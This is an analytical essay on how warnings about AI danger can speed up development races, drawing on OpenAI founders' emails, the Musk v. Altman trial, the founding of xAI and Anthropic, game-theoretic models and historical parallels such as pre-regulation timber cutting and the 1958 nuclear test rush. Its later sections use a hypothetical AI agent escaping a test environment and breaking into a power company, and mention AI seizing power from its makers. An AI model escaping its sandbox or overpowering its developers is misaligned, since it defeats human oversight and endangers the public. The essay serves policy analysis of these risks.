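OpenAI's founders put much of this argument in writing. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The May email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and the online archive Tech Emails lists it among the documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

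Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" in 2015 for worrying about what AI might do to people (Fortune, 2026). Evidence submitted before the trial showed that Musk and Altman agreed that year to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits, including what the founders had promised (Fortune, 2026).

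Alarm about AI probably helped cause OpenAI's founding. The emails were private and predate the company by months, so Altman was not defending a decision to the public. But he was asking for help from a rich man who already feared AI, and may have chosen the argument to suit him. In the May email, Altman also cites no particular evidence of danger. He takes the danger for granted and concentrates on who should be first.

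Once OpenAI existed, fear of a rival made its founders want to move faster. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He asked for "a high sense of urgency" and told Greg Brockman, another founder, to offer researchers more money. But Musk was reacting to DeepMind's progress and his view of its aims, rather than to public evidence that AI was dangerous.

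The founders reacted differently to a warning about their own plans. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", and neither man suggested working more slowly.

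In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and sketched a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company and then to a government project. The news from China supported a change that they already favoured. Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported a conversation in which Musk said that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure for OpenAI, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

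By September the founders had begun to distrust one another. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create one. For the same reason, they objected to a company structure that would let Musk, a fellow founder, become a dictator if he chose to.

### xAI, Anthropic and Altman's post about Yudkowsky

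Documents show that Musk formed his own AI company, xAI, before he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume (2023), lists X.AI Corp. as formed on 9 March, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* dates the letter to 22 March. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* also puts the founding in the weeks before Musk signed. xAI looks like an example of alarm leading to entry because he launched it in July, after signing the letter. A running account of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, also places the letter shortly before the company's incorporation.

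The letter therefore cannot have led Musk to form the company, though the worries behind it might have. At the launch he gave a version of the familiar argument, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it "in a good way, sort of hopefully" (DailyAI, *Musk’s mission for xAI*). The Tribune reported that he had accused OpenAI and Google of developing AI without considering the risks to humans. Kyle Kosic, one of his employees, instead called monopolisation by a couple of entities the biggest danger of AI and welcomed more competition for that reason (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*).

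Registering a company costs little and does not prove that Musk had decided to build anything by 9 March, but he did it before the public campaign for a pause had begun, let alone failed. His July explanation could at least as easily be a later justification as his original reason. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter, he called it "just an open, non-binding letter".

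Anthropic has stated the argument more openly than any other developer. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it calls its position a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's founders had already been building some of the world's most advanced models at OpenAI. They left partly because they disagreed with OpenAI over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Alarm plausibly led them to start a separate company, which added a competitor to a race they were already in.

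In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

If Altman was right, warnings about AI helped to create two of the leading developers, which would be a larger backfire than anything in the emails. But he made the remark eight years later, about a prominent critic of the company, and the May 2015 email mentions Google but not Yudkowsky. A warning can also interest someone in AGI without convincing them that they would build it more carefully than others. Altman's post is better evidence that warnings attracted talent and money than that they persuaded anyone of a duty to be first.

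### The Manhattan Project after the fear had gone

The wartime project that Altman took as a model began with fear of a more dangerous rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists.

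It was also mistaken about how far Germany would get. By the time the American project reached full scale in 1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept their own effort small. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

The American work did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining had disappeared, but almost nobody followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American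 lives, and some because they feared for their careers.

The United States started its atomic bomb project out of real fear of a worse rival. But by late 1944 the project had money, staff and a new purpose, and could continue without the threat of a German bomb. An AI company that entered the race because of a rival would also have investors, employees and customers by the time it learned that the rival was slower or more careful than it had feared. The parallel is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan and had a use for the weapon.

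The comparison also fails because an atomic bomb mostly threatens the people it is aimed at, whereas uncontrolled AI could threaten everyone, including its developers. The physicists did briefly consider one such danger, which was that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The work continued after calculations showed that the atmosphere would not ignite, but nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

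### Whether a careful leader could make the race safer

The argument for racing does not depend entirely on the motives of the people who make it. A careful developer that is ahead might set norms that others copy, learn how to make the most advanced systems safe, and use its lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but set out the case that safety research needs frontier AI. Findings from weak models may not hold for strong ones, and strong models may be able to do much of the safety research themselves. On this view, a developer that stays behind the frontier for safety reasons cannot do the most important safety research.

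They reply that racing leaves less time for that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Suppose that four generations of AI remain before superintelligence, each lasting a year at an unhurried pace and six months in a race. Researchers would have 48 months without a race and 24 with one. A leader that finished six months ahead and spent its whole lead on safety would have 30, so its racing would have helped only if its rival would have raced anyway.

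Safety research also depends on developers being able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has a safety line much like Fudenberg and Koh's. Tests can show that a model is about to cross the line, but this is of little use to a developer that cannot pause without falling behind. Much of the research that a careful leader would do therefore loses its value if the leader has to keep racing.

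Developers' records on restraint are mixed. In November 2015 Altman planned for OpenAI's bylaws to require the board's consent before researchers released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails the company published. OpenAI later promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, reportedly never kept the promise. Anthropic used a lead to be cautious, but for less than a year. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

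In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to build a lead over China that it could partly "cash in" for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a government with a lead might not use it for safety. The Trump administration has made global AI dominance its aim while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

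Katzke and Futerman add that a state's lead may not last long enough to use. China can keep up if it can steal American research. If it can't, and it believes that superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it has a reason to attack American data centres before the work is finished. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use. This objection applies much more to states than to companies, because companies cannot bomb each other's data centres.

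The argument for a careful leader also assumes that care makes a large difference, which is doubtful if nobody knows how to control superintelligence. In the decision rule, suppose both developers would run a 90% risk of catastrophe and racing adds another 5%. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × (10 − 6) − 3 = −2.2, so even a developer that trusted itself completely would hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing makes this situation more likely, because an AI that could overpower every army could also overpower its makers. For one state to get that far ahead, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

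Controlling the AI is also just one part of the problem. Of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, only one begins with an AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes. The others are deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of power to AI that behaves as intended. A developer with excellent technical safety methods could still cause a war if it appeared to be winning the race.

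Developers also judge for themselves which of them is careful. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. Some of OpenAI's staff then founded Anthropic, and one of OpenAI's founders started xAI. Each new company had a reason to think itself safer than an existing one, which left four developers where there had been one. At least some of them must have overestimated themselves, unless each was safer than all the earlier ones.

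Musk's testimony shows that such a judgement can rest on very little. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he said OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. His own company, xAI, was also for-profit. When asked about OpenAI's "safety card", he replied, "Why would it be a card?" The term is an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safety tests. xAI publishes similar documents and calls them model cards.

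A developer's belief that it is the most responsible can be self-serving and still be true, since one developer presumably is the most careful. But developers are poor judges of whether they are that one, and a warning about AI in general doesn't help them judge. A warning about a particular company, such as a failed safety test, gives its rivals at least some evidence that they would do better.

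### When racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue that a developer cannot treat its rival's speed as fixed. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust it for the dangers of racing and for the chance that winning brings less power than expected. After these adjustments, a developer gets 3 if its rival paces, whether the developer races or paces. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing.

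They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than pacing and is sometimes better, so a developer that could not influence its rival would still have reason to race. Their argument depends on the claim that restraint makes a rival less likely to race.

The risk of provoking a rival is a good reason for restraint only when the rival is undecided and racing would make it substantially more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but their numbers allow a rough test. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if the developer paces, which makes pacing worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If racing raises the rival's chance to 70%, racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, and the developer should pace. If racing raises it only to 50%, racing is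 worth 2, and the developer should race. If the rival has a 70% chance of racing even when the developer paces, pacing is worth only 0.9, while racing is worth at least 1 even if it makes the rival certain to race.

Katzke and Futerman think states would need less reassurance than this. They describe a trust dilemma, like the earlier game in which each developer did best by copying the other. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They take this to suggest that even highly imperfect inspections could prevent a race.

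A state that believes its rival is reckless will find it much harder to hold back. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, because the rival would probably cause a catastrophe, the state needs to be about 58% sure that the rival will hold back too. A warning can raise this required confidence without changing anyone's estimate of what the rival will do.

### Whether China is trying to get there first

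When American developers say that someone will build superintelligence anyway, they usually mean China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, finds little public sign that China is determined to race to superintelligence. The two countries do not have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from looser rules at home.

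This evidence is limited because a secret programme would leave few public signs, and Chinese companies can build very capable systems without a national plan to reach superintelligence first. The evidence still weakens the case for racing, because the danger of provoking a rival is greatest when the rival has not yet decided to race. If American leaders respond to each warning about AI by promising to beat China, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to compete.

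Instead of trying to win the race, a careful developer can also try to make its rivals safer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons, just as neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of superintelligence. Under the decision rule, a developer that thinks its rival runs a 50% risk would gain as much from halving that risk as from racing. It could do this without building superintelligence first, but it would have to find safety methods that work on the rival's systems and persuade the rival to use them.

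## Racing to act before regulation arrives

A warning about AI makes regulation more likely, because frightened voters and officials want something done. A developer that expects limits next year may hurry to do this year what the law will later forbid, which is known as the announcement effect. The developer may do this even if it fully accepts the warning and doesn't think it is more careful than its rivals, as long as it believes it now has more to lose by waiting.

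### What an expected rule does to the decision

In the decision rule, a shared alarm cut the gain from racing from +4.6 to −3.4, assuming that a developer that held back kept a 40% chance of winning. Suppose the alarm also leads the developer to expect a law against training any model more capable than those that already exist. If it waits and its rival doesn't, the rival will have the best model that anyone can legally own. If the developer's chance of winning after holding back (p0) falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the gain from racing is

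(0.6 − 0.1) × (70 − 42) − 9 = +5

The developer now races, even though it thinks AI is much more dangerous than it did before the alarm. It races whenever p0 is below about 0.28, but it has a stronger reason to race than before the alarm only if p0 is below about 0.11.

Racing can be the better choice for a developer even if the law might not pass. If p0 will be 0.1 with the law and 0.4 without it, racing is better once the developer thinks the law has more than about a 40% chance of passing.

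A long gap between a law's announcement and its start gives developers time to finish a model. If a training run takes four months, they can complete one before a rule that begins next year, but not before one that begins next month. An exemption for existing systems makes finishing early worthwhile. If the law covered old and new models alike, the rival could not secure a lead by hurrying, so p0 would return to about 0.4 and the gain to −3.4.

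Developers also have a reason to rush if a rule will base limits on their current compute use. For example, a government might plan to cap each developer's yearly training compute at 80% of what it used in the year before the rule starts. A developer that would have used 100 units can raise its cap from 80 to 120 by using 150 instead. The 50 extra units let it use 120 more over the rule's first three years, so it may train models that it doesn't much want.

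### Landowners who cut their trees early

Some of the best evidence that people rush to act before regulation reaches them comes from forestry. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits damage to an endangered species' habitat, but it restricts landowners only once the species lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. An owner without woodpeckers could legally avoid that cost by cutting the pines before any birds arrived. A guide from the National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique.

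*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether landowners cut timber early to avoid restrictions protecting red-cockaded woodpeckers. It used data from 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. The birds travel at most about 15 miles to find a new home, so owners with more colonies within that distance faced a greater risk of restrictions. After accounting for the trees' age, value and species, Lueck and Michael estimated that an owner with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand. The slight threat from seven colonies made almost no difference, raising the chance to 44.3%, but with 171 colonies it was 50.9%.

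Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably cut very early, rather than all of them cutting slightly early. One landowner, Ben Cone, cut his trees at 40 years instead of 80.

This study compares people who had more reason to fear a rule with people who had less reason to fear it at the same time. Evidence on AI races usually lacks this kind of comparison. The effect is smaller, and could be due to chance, when only colonies within five miles are counted. Lueck and Michael also could not tell whether the Act harmed the woodpecker overall. They estimate that early cutting removed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies. But the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and the data do not show how much habitat that saved.

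*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimated that the prospect of habitat rules also led other landowners to develop their land about a year sooner. When North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months.

### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn applied similar reasoning to climate policy in *Public policies against global warming* (2008). He argued that if oil and coal owners expect climate policies to reduce the future price of their fuel, they will extract it sooner. The extra supply lowers today's price, so people burn more and the climate warms faster. Sinn named this outcome the green paradox, and in *The Green Paradox* (2009) he compared gradually tightening policies to "an announced expropriation".

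*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) illustrates the theory with a simple model in which extraction costs nothing and demand stays the same. At an interest rate of 3%, oil use would fall by about 1.8% a year without any law, as the remaining oil became scarcer and more expensive. A cap at 17% of the starting level from 2050 would limit use until 2110. The paper's formula implies that owners would sell an extra 14% or so of the original stock before 2050, which they would otherwise have sold during those 60 years.

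To test the theory, Norman and Schlenker used the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited American greenhouse gas emissions. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether it would pass, so they could compare the daily odds with oil prices. When the odds rose, oil prices for future delivery fell, and they fell more for later delivery dates. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised global oil use at the time by 2%.

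Two findings count against the possibility that falling oil prices made the bill easier to pass, rather than the other way round. The effect was stronger on days when the odds moved sharply, and committee meetings that Congress had scheduled well in advance caused most of those moves. Changes in the odds also did not predict the previous day's prices.

The bill never became law, but Norman and Schlenker estimate that the debate over it added 8 million tonnes to oil consumption, roughly what the world uses in a day. In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) studied coal prices when the Senate's effort collapsed in April 2010 and concluded that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide. The collapse came in the same week as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, so its effect on fuel prices is hard to isolate. Both amounts are tiny relative to world energy use, but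 they suggest that a failed bill can cause a rush to use fuel without delivering the cuts it was meant to bring.

A lower price doesn't always lead to more pollution. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) examined the American Acid Rain Program, which became law in November 1990 but did not limit power plants' sulphur emissions until January 1995. Coal prices fell in the meantime, as the theory predicts. Power plants as a whole still did not burn significantly more coal or switch to dirtier coal, although plants that could buy flexibly did burn more. Most coal moved under long-term contracts, and where state regulators had to approve plants' compliance plans in advance, plants bought cleaner coal.

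AI developers may face similar practical limits. A developer that already uses all its chips cannot do much more before a deadline, even if it has strong reasons to.

A rush to burn oil also differs from a rush to train AI models because it leaves less oil for later. A developer that trains a model early doesn't use up anything comparable, and can use the model to help build the next one.

### Thirty-seven nuclear tests in seven weeks

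The rush to test nuclear weapons in 1958 is a closer parallel to an AI race, because it involved rivals, a dangerous technology and a public warning. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and a movement to limit testing gained strength. Eisenhower (1958) recalled in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that on 22 August 1958 he had offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened on 31 October.

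The weapons laboratories had ten weeks to test before an expected suspension of nuclear testing. McCone (1958), in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, asked Eisenhower to approve tests that "could be fired by October 31", and gave the suspension as the reason. Eisenhower agreed on 29 August. A dated decision like this, with a stated motive, would settle whether an AI developer had hurried to act before regulation.

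*Operation Hardtack II*, the official history (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982), reports that the government originally scheduled 14 nuclear test shots for that autumn. It raised the number to 32 and later to 38, and fired 37 of them between 12 September and 30 October. The crew had the last device ready on a balloon for 31 October, but disarmed it after midnight because the blast could have damaged a nearby town.

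The United States fired 37 shots, 23 more than originally scheduled, which gives a rough idea of how much testing the deadline added. But 18 of the 37 were safety experiments, most of them very small, to check that a damaged weapon would not explode. The rivalry with the Soviet Union was also intensifying, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes that year's burst of testing partly to the arms race and partly to the coming moratorium.

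Both countries tested far more in 1958 than the year before, and then stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*:

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| **Soviet Union** | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over 1958 to 1960, that is about 26 American and 11 Soviet tests a year, fewer than in 1957, so the rush did not cancel the benefit of the pause while the pause lasted. But the rush gave weapons designers results to work on during the pause, and Time observed that the stoppage "brought no immediate shutdown of nuclear-weapons development". Similarly, an AI company that finished a training run just before a pause could spend the pause studying and using the model.

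The Soviet Union broke the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962, partly in response and partly because it expected a permanent ban on atmospheric tests, which came in 1963.

### Chips, training runs and releases

AI companies have bought chips early to get ahead of export controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American restrictions. The restrictions came in October, and Tencent said in November that it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations.

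The United States imposed those controls mainly to limit China's military and technological progress. The case therefore shows that AI companies respond to an expected rule, but not that a warning about dangerous AI can prompt the same response. Stockpiling is also weak evidence of faster development, since a company may buy next year's chips now and not use them until next year.

Sometimes the expected rule is never enforced. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published controls on advanced chips and some AI models. According to JD Supra, it did not require compliance until 15 May, which gave buyers four months. In May the department announced that it would not enforce the requirements, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Any company that had hurried to buy chips kept them.

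The department left companies much less time in November 2026, when it restricted remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad that ran on chips they could not legally import. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Chinese companies still had reason to expect such a rule. Months earlier, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to close the same loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

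Early reports describe delays rather than a rush. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that Tencent's president said the company's next model would take longer to train. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, describes thousands of advanced Nvidia chips reportedly going up for sale after the rule.

But the rule still leaves companies some time to act before its deadlines. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) explains that shipments already on their way can finish by 21 December, and that companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. A Chinese developer with a half-finished training run on rented chips has an obvious reason to complete it before the February deadline, but it is speculation to say that any developer is doing so.

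There is no well-known case of a developer hurrying a training run to beat a regulation. Outsiders might not learn of one, because companies rarely say when or why they start training, and a company avoiding a safety law would have little reason to disclose it.

Releases are easier to check because their dates are public. The European Union's AI Act gave companies an incentive to release general-purpose models before 2 August 2025, since those models had until August 2027 to comply with rules that applied to later ones immediately. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after that deadline. If the extra time had mattered much to OpenAI, it would probably have released GPT-5 a week earlier. But this is only one release, and a law that threatened to block a model altogether would create a much stronger incentive.

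### When an expected rule discourages investment

An expected rule can also slow developers down before it takes effect. Owners of coal reserves may want to sell quickly, but investors considering a new coal power plant have to ask whether it will still be allowed to run in 20 years. *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies* (2018) compares these effects using two models of the energy system. In the models, investors start to abandon coal power about ten years before strong climate policies begin, and this reduces emissions by more than the rush to sell fuel increases them. The models simulate policies that governments had not adopted, so they show only that the drop in investment can outweigh the rush to sell.

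In the decision rule, this deterrent lowers V, the value of winning. Take the developer that would gain +5 by racing to beat a law, and suppose that the law would also restrict what the winner could do with its AI. If V falls from 100 to 80 and nothing else changes, the gain is

0.5 × (56 − 42) − 0.6 × 0.15 × 80 = −0.2

and the developer no longer races. Losing a fifth of the prize is enough to cancel the rush.

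Which effect is stronger probably depends on how long an investment takes to pay off. A company can finish a training run in months and start selling the model soon afterwards, whereas a data centre takes years to earn back its cost. An expected law could therefore lead a developer to train models sooner on the chips it has but be more cautious about building data centres.

The response to the remote-access rule shows signs of this caution. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reported Alibaba's warning that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. But these companies were responding to a rule already in force, so the figures show how regulation can affect investment,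 not how the expectation of regulation does.

### How to write a rule that developers cannot beat

Governments can weaken a rush to act before regulation by removing what developers gain from it. If a rule covers existing systems, a company can't exempt a model by finishing it before the deadline. If a rule caps computing power at a share of past use, the government can base the cap on a year that ended before anyone discussed the rule, so that developers can't raise their caps by using more now.

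If a rule takes effect at once, companies can't rush to act before it applies, but they also have no time to comply, and officials have less chance to find mistakes in it. The remote-access rule is a compromise that takes effect three days after it is announced but allows 90 days to get a licence. It is hard to surprise companies with a rule that needs a vote, because the debate itself gives notice. Oil prices, for example, moved with the Waxman-Markey bill's chances long before Congress could have passed it.

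Governments can also promise not to penalise those who hold back. In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service introduced its Safe Harbor programme, in which a landowner protects an agreed number of woodpeckers and faces no further restrictions if more arrive. Lueck and Michael expected this to reduce early cutting but not end it. An equivalent for AI might guarantee that a developer that paused voluntarily could later build anything its rivals were allowed to keep. In the decision rule, this would raise p0, which the expected law had lowered. The guarantee would work only if developers believed it, and they might doubt that a later government would honour it.

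### What American developers could expect by late 2026

American developers have good reason to expect more regulation, but they can't be sure what form it will take. In September 2026, the month of the public calls for pacing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

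If the Act would criminalise some of today's systems, as Reason's title claims, a developer would gain little by finishing another before it passed. The narrower ban could cause a bigger rush, because a developer that expected it might try to automate its research first and then keep the improved models, even if it had to stop using them to build better ones. Whether it could keep them would depend on how Congress treated existing systems.

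The government has begun to control releases without a licensing law. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for officials to examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

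Anthropic's experience gives developers little reason to rush a release, because the government made it withdraw models that were already available. It gives them less reason to delay training, since a developer can train a model and use it for its own research before asking anyone's permission to release it. A developer that expects controls to cover that work too has a reason to do as much of it as possible before the controls take effect.

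## A warning can be read as news that a decisive capability is near

Evidence of danger may give a developer a reason to speed up even if it expects no new rules and doesn't consider itself more careful than its rivals. An AI system that could do great harm can usually do many useful things too. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also find flaws so the bank can fix them, and it can probably write good software. Rivals who read about the danger learn how capable the system is, and some of them will want one like it.

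Some dangers reveal very little capability. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice is dangerous, but nobody would conclude from it that AI will soon decide wars. An AI agent's break-in to a power company's network reveals more capability, because few people could do that.

### How one incident changes two beliefs

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a decisive capability is near, meaning less than two years away, and a 30% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. It sees no connection between the two. Then an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into a power company. The table gives invented figures for how likely such an incident would be, depending on whether the capability is near and whether AI is hard to control.

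| | Belief before | Chance of the incident | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not near, easy to control | 56% | 5% | 24% |
| Not near, hard to control | 24% | 10% | 21% |
| Near, easy to control | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| Near, hard to control | 6% | 60% | 31% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. The developer multiplies its earlier belief in each case by the chance of the incident in that case, then divides by the sum of the four results, which is 11.6%. Its estimate of the chance that AI is hard to control rises from 30% to 52%, but its estimate of the chance that a decisive capability is near also rises, from 20% to 55%.

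Another incident might change only the developer's belief about control. It might have a 30% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if AI is easy to control, regardless of how near the capability is. After such an incident, the developer would raise its estimate that AI is hard to control to 56% and leave its estimate that the capability is near at 20%. It would be slightly more afraid than in the first example but would have no new reason to hurry.

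How much a developer learns about capability from an incident also depends on what it already knows. A lab whose own unreleased model could have done the same thing learns little. Labs further behind learn much more, and so do governments that have not followed AI closely.

In the decision rule, news of a decisive capability raises V, the value of winning, and lowers v, the value of the rival's win. Keep the risks from the shared alarm, which cut the gain from racing to −3.4, but raise V from 100 to 200 and cut v from 60 to 20. The gain becomes

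0.2 × (140 − 14) − 0.6 × 0.15 × 200 = +7.2

That is more than the +4.6 before the alarm, so the warning has backfired. With a bigger prize, the developer also has more to lose in a catastrophe, and the expected loss from racing doubles from 9 to 18. But the benefit of a better chance of winning grows much more, from 5.6 to 25.2. The developer would now accept an added risk of up to 21%, compared with 9.3% after an alarm that carried no news of capability.

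The warning backfires only if the developer moves about three quarters of the way to the new values, to a V of about 175 and a v of about 30. If the developer moves only a third of the way, the gain is roughly zero.

### Learning that a rival is close, or far ahead

A warning may also reveal where each developer stands. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how that knowledge affects safety by extending Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. In their version, two states compete, and luck matters as well as performance, k, which is again capability minus safety level. State 1 wins with probability

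e^(m × k1) / (e^(m × k1) + e^(m × k2))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, a 73% chance if m is 10, and a better than 99% chance if m is 50.

When each state can see the other's capability, the size of the gap determines how careful they are. The effect is easiest to see in the extreme case where the slightest lead wins for certain. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by enmity (how much a state minds losing), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the results are:

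| Gap in capability | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

States become calmer when they learn that they are far apart in the race, because the leader can be careful and still win. But they cut back on safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close together.

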